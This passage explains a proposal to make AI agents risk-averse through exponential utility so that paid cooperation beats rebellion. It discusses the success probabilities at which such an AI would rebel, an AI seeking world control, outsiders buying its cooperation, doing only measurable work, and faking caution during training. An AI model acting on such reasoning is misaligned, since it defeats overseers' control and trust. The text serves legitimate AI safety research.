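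An AI that maximizes expected utility also avoids the reversals of CVaR, provided it keeps applying the same utility function to the same total. A trader could make a guaranteed profit from the naive CVaR agent, but not from this AI. Thornley and MacAskill take this as evidence that reasoning would not lead a capable AI to abandon the preference, and for the same reason they reject rank-dependent utility, which reweights probabilities as distortion measures do.

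Any fixed concave utility of total wealth keeps the AI's plans consistent over time. The exponential is chosen because the risk aversion it produces does not depend on wealth. The AI therefore does not take more risks as its savings grow, and trainers can check its choices without knowing what it owns or expects to earn.

They also reply to the argument that risk aversion makes no sense over many repeated choices. An agent with exponential utility that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole set, so repetition gives it no reason to change its choice. This additivity counts in favour of stability, but it also led to the charge of 309 million for a million small risks.

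Discounting can still make the AI change its plans, as it did the agent in Jaquette's example. Suppose that in seven years the AI will choose between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100, and that it discounts at 10% a year. Today those amounts are worth about half as much, so the risk seems small. The gamble has a certainty equivalent of $22.4 in today's money, against $20.5 for the certain payment, so the AI plans to gamble. If it revalues the choice when the time comes, the gamble is worth only $38, and it takes the $40. This reversal is an inference from the earlier results on discounted exponential utility. It makes the AI more cautious, which is the safer direction, and the AI can avoid the reversal by always valuing payments from the same starting date.

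### Objections and replies

The proposal offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed. An AI sure of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997 and would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. If it thought it had a 90% chance of being paid, it would rebel once its chance of success passed about 90%. Critics argue that a risk-averse AI would wait, whereas a risk-neutral one might rebel early, fail and alert everyone to the danger. Supporters reply that an early attempt might succeed, and that developers could use the time to buy help from the risk-averse AI. For example, they could give it money to spend as it liked and learn its goals from what it bought. Which side is right depends largely on how often early rebellions would succeed, which nobody has measured.

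An AI with this utility would also give up a lot to avoid outcomes it considers terrible. Thornley and MacAskill describe one that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. It might therefore want to control the world to prevent such outcomes.

They answer that the AI would value softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling reduces the chance of this catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI is paid and makes 394 blue paperclips, which removes about 98% of the disutility. That leaves a 9.8% chance of an unsoftened catastrophe, just below the 10% from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

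This answer assumes that the AI still gets paid during a catastrophe and can spend the money. Many catastrophes would make that less likely, for example by destroying the company that pays. The AI's obedience depends on a similar condition. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an AI with a 90% chance of being paid and spending the money in a catastrophe will follow instructions that raise the risk of one by a factor of up to about 10. For it to accept a factor of 1,000, that chance would have to be 99.9%. They conclude that companies should not combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

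If small payments can win the AI's cooperation, outsiders could also try to buy it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the whole universe from a stranger. This protects the developer only while the AI trusts it more than any outsider to pay. An outsider that seemed more reliable could also win the AI's cooperation with a modest offer.

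Some critics worry about work that is hard to check, such as AI safety research, because an AI that works for pay has a reason to do only as well as its employer can measure. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until people can judge the work. In their example, a five-year delay raises the required payment from $394 to about $633. They also note that an AI can be risk-averse about its own money without being risk-averse when it acts for others. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that cautious traders take suitable risks with the fund's money.

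Perhaps the hardest objection is that developers who could reliably instil risk aversion could presumably instil good goals as well. The reply is that risk aversion is an easier target, because many degrees of it would be enough, almost any goal is compatible with it, and a trainer can calculate the right answer to a choice between gambles. However, an AI that already wants power and understands its training could fake caution until it sees a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to instil risk aversion before the AI reaches that stage. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

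### Paying in training

One of the proposed training methods offers the AI choices between small gambles with real prizes and rewards it for choosing as the target utility function would. The other pays the AI during its ordinary training. If $A_t$ is its total payment after step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward for that step, the trainer sets the payment so that

$$u(A_t)-u(A_{t-1})=k\,r_t$$

for a small constant $k$, ignoring discounting. The intermediate terms cancel over a run, as they did in Chávez and Li's calculation, so the AI's utility at the end is a constant plus $k$ times its total reward. The policy that earns the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected utility of money.

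With $\beta=0.01$ and $k=0.1$, the first reward of 1 earns $10.54 and the second $11.78. Each reward of 1 has to earn more than the one before because each extra dollar adds less utility. The tenth would need an infinite payment, so the trainer has to limit the total reward or choose a smaller $k$.

The method leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which weakens it as a way of instilling values. An AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would behave the same way during training as one that valued money as intended, so the formula cannot be used to predict whether an AI will learn to value money. Thornley and MacAskill add that the total reward must be able to take more than two values. With only two, an agent maximises its chance of the better one, whatever its attitude to risk.

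### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can afford to offer real gambles only for small sums, so the caution has to carry over to stakes larger than any in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used written choices to test whether it does. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then raised the prizes by up to 98 orders of magnitude and asked the models to choose between a safer option comparable to cooperating and a riskier one comparable to rebelling.

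| Training of Qwen3-8B | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |
| Preference training on pairs of answers | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on cautious answers | 70% |

Results were similar for smaller and larger Qwen models and for Gemma and Llama models. A separately trained reward model scored cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time. That is an easier task, because the reward model only has to recognise a good answer.

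An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports no significant loss of general knowledge after training, and says the caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

The rise from 2% to 70% is large for training on such small sums, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider 70% reliable enough for a failsafe. A model that chose safely 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would make ten safe choices in a row less than 3% of the time. The test prompt also includes the prizes and probabilities, whereas an agent with a real opportunity would have to notice it and estimate its chances, and might suspect a test. The results show that a learned rule for answering questions about gambles can extend to huge numbers, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with actual power.

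### Whose attitude to risk

With all these methods, someone must still choose how cautious the agent should be. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish two kinds of AI agent in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They argue that a proxy agent, which represents a particular user, should share that user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool does a particular job for many people, so they think its developer should set its attitude to risk or limit it tightly. They also warn that an agent matched to a reckless user could endanger others, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm.

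A proxy agent with the wrong value of $\beta$ can misrepresent its user even on modest bets. Given an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, a person with exponential utility should accept if $\beta=0.005$ and refuse if $\beta=0.01$. But a user's everyday choices are a poor guide to how the agent should treat a catastrophe, because values of $\beta$ that look almost the same for small losses can give charges of 2.2 and 309 for a rare large one. Somebody therefore has to set the agent's attitude to such risks directly.

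Liu and colleagues' adjustable model makes this a practical matter, because it lets users choose the risk level. Giving users that choice seems reasonable when they bear the consequences themselves, as with a dull film review, but it is harder to justify when a harmful answer could hurt other people.

Even when users each bear only their own losses, they can overlook a danger to the whole group. Suppose a million people each accept a 5% chance that their copy of an agent will make a mistake that costs them 100. If the mistakes are independent, the total loss will be close to 5 million. If all the copies share one hidden flaw, there is a 5% chance that everyone loses at once, for a total of 100 million. Each user faces the same gamble in both cases and so would make the same choice, whatever their attitude to risk. The CVaR of the total at 0.05 is a loss of about 5 million in the first case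 and 100 million in the second, but only someone responsible for all the copies, such as the developer or a regulator, has reason to calculate it.
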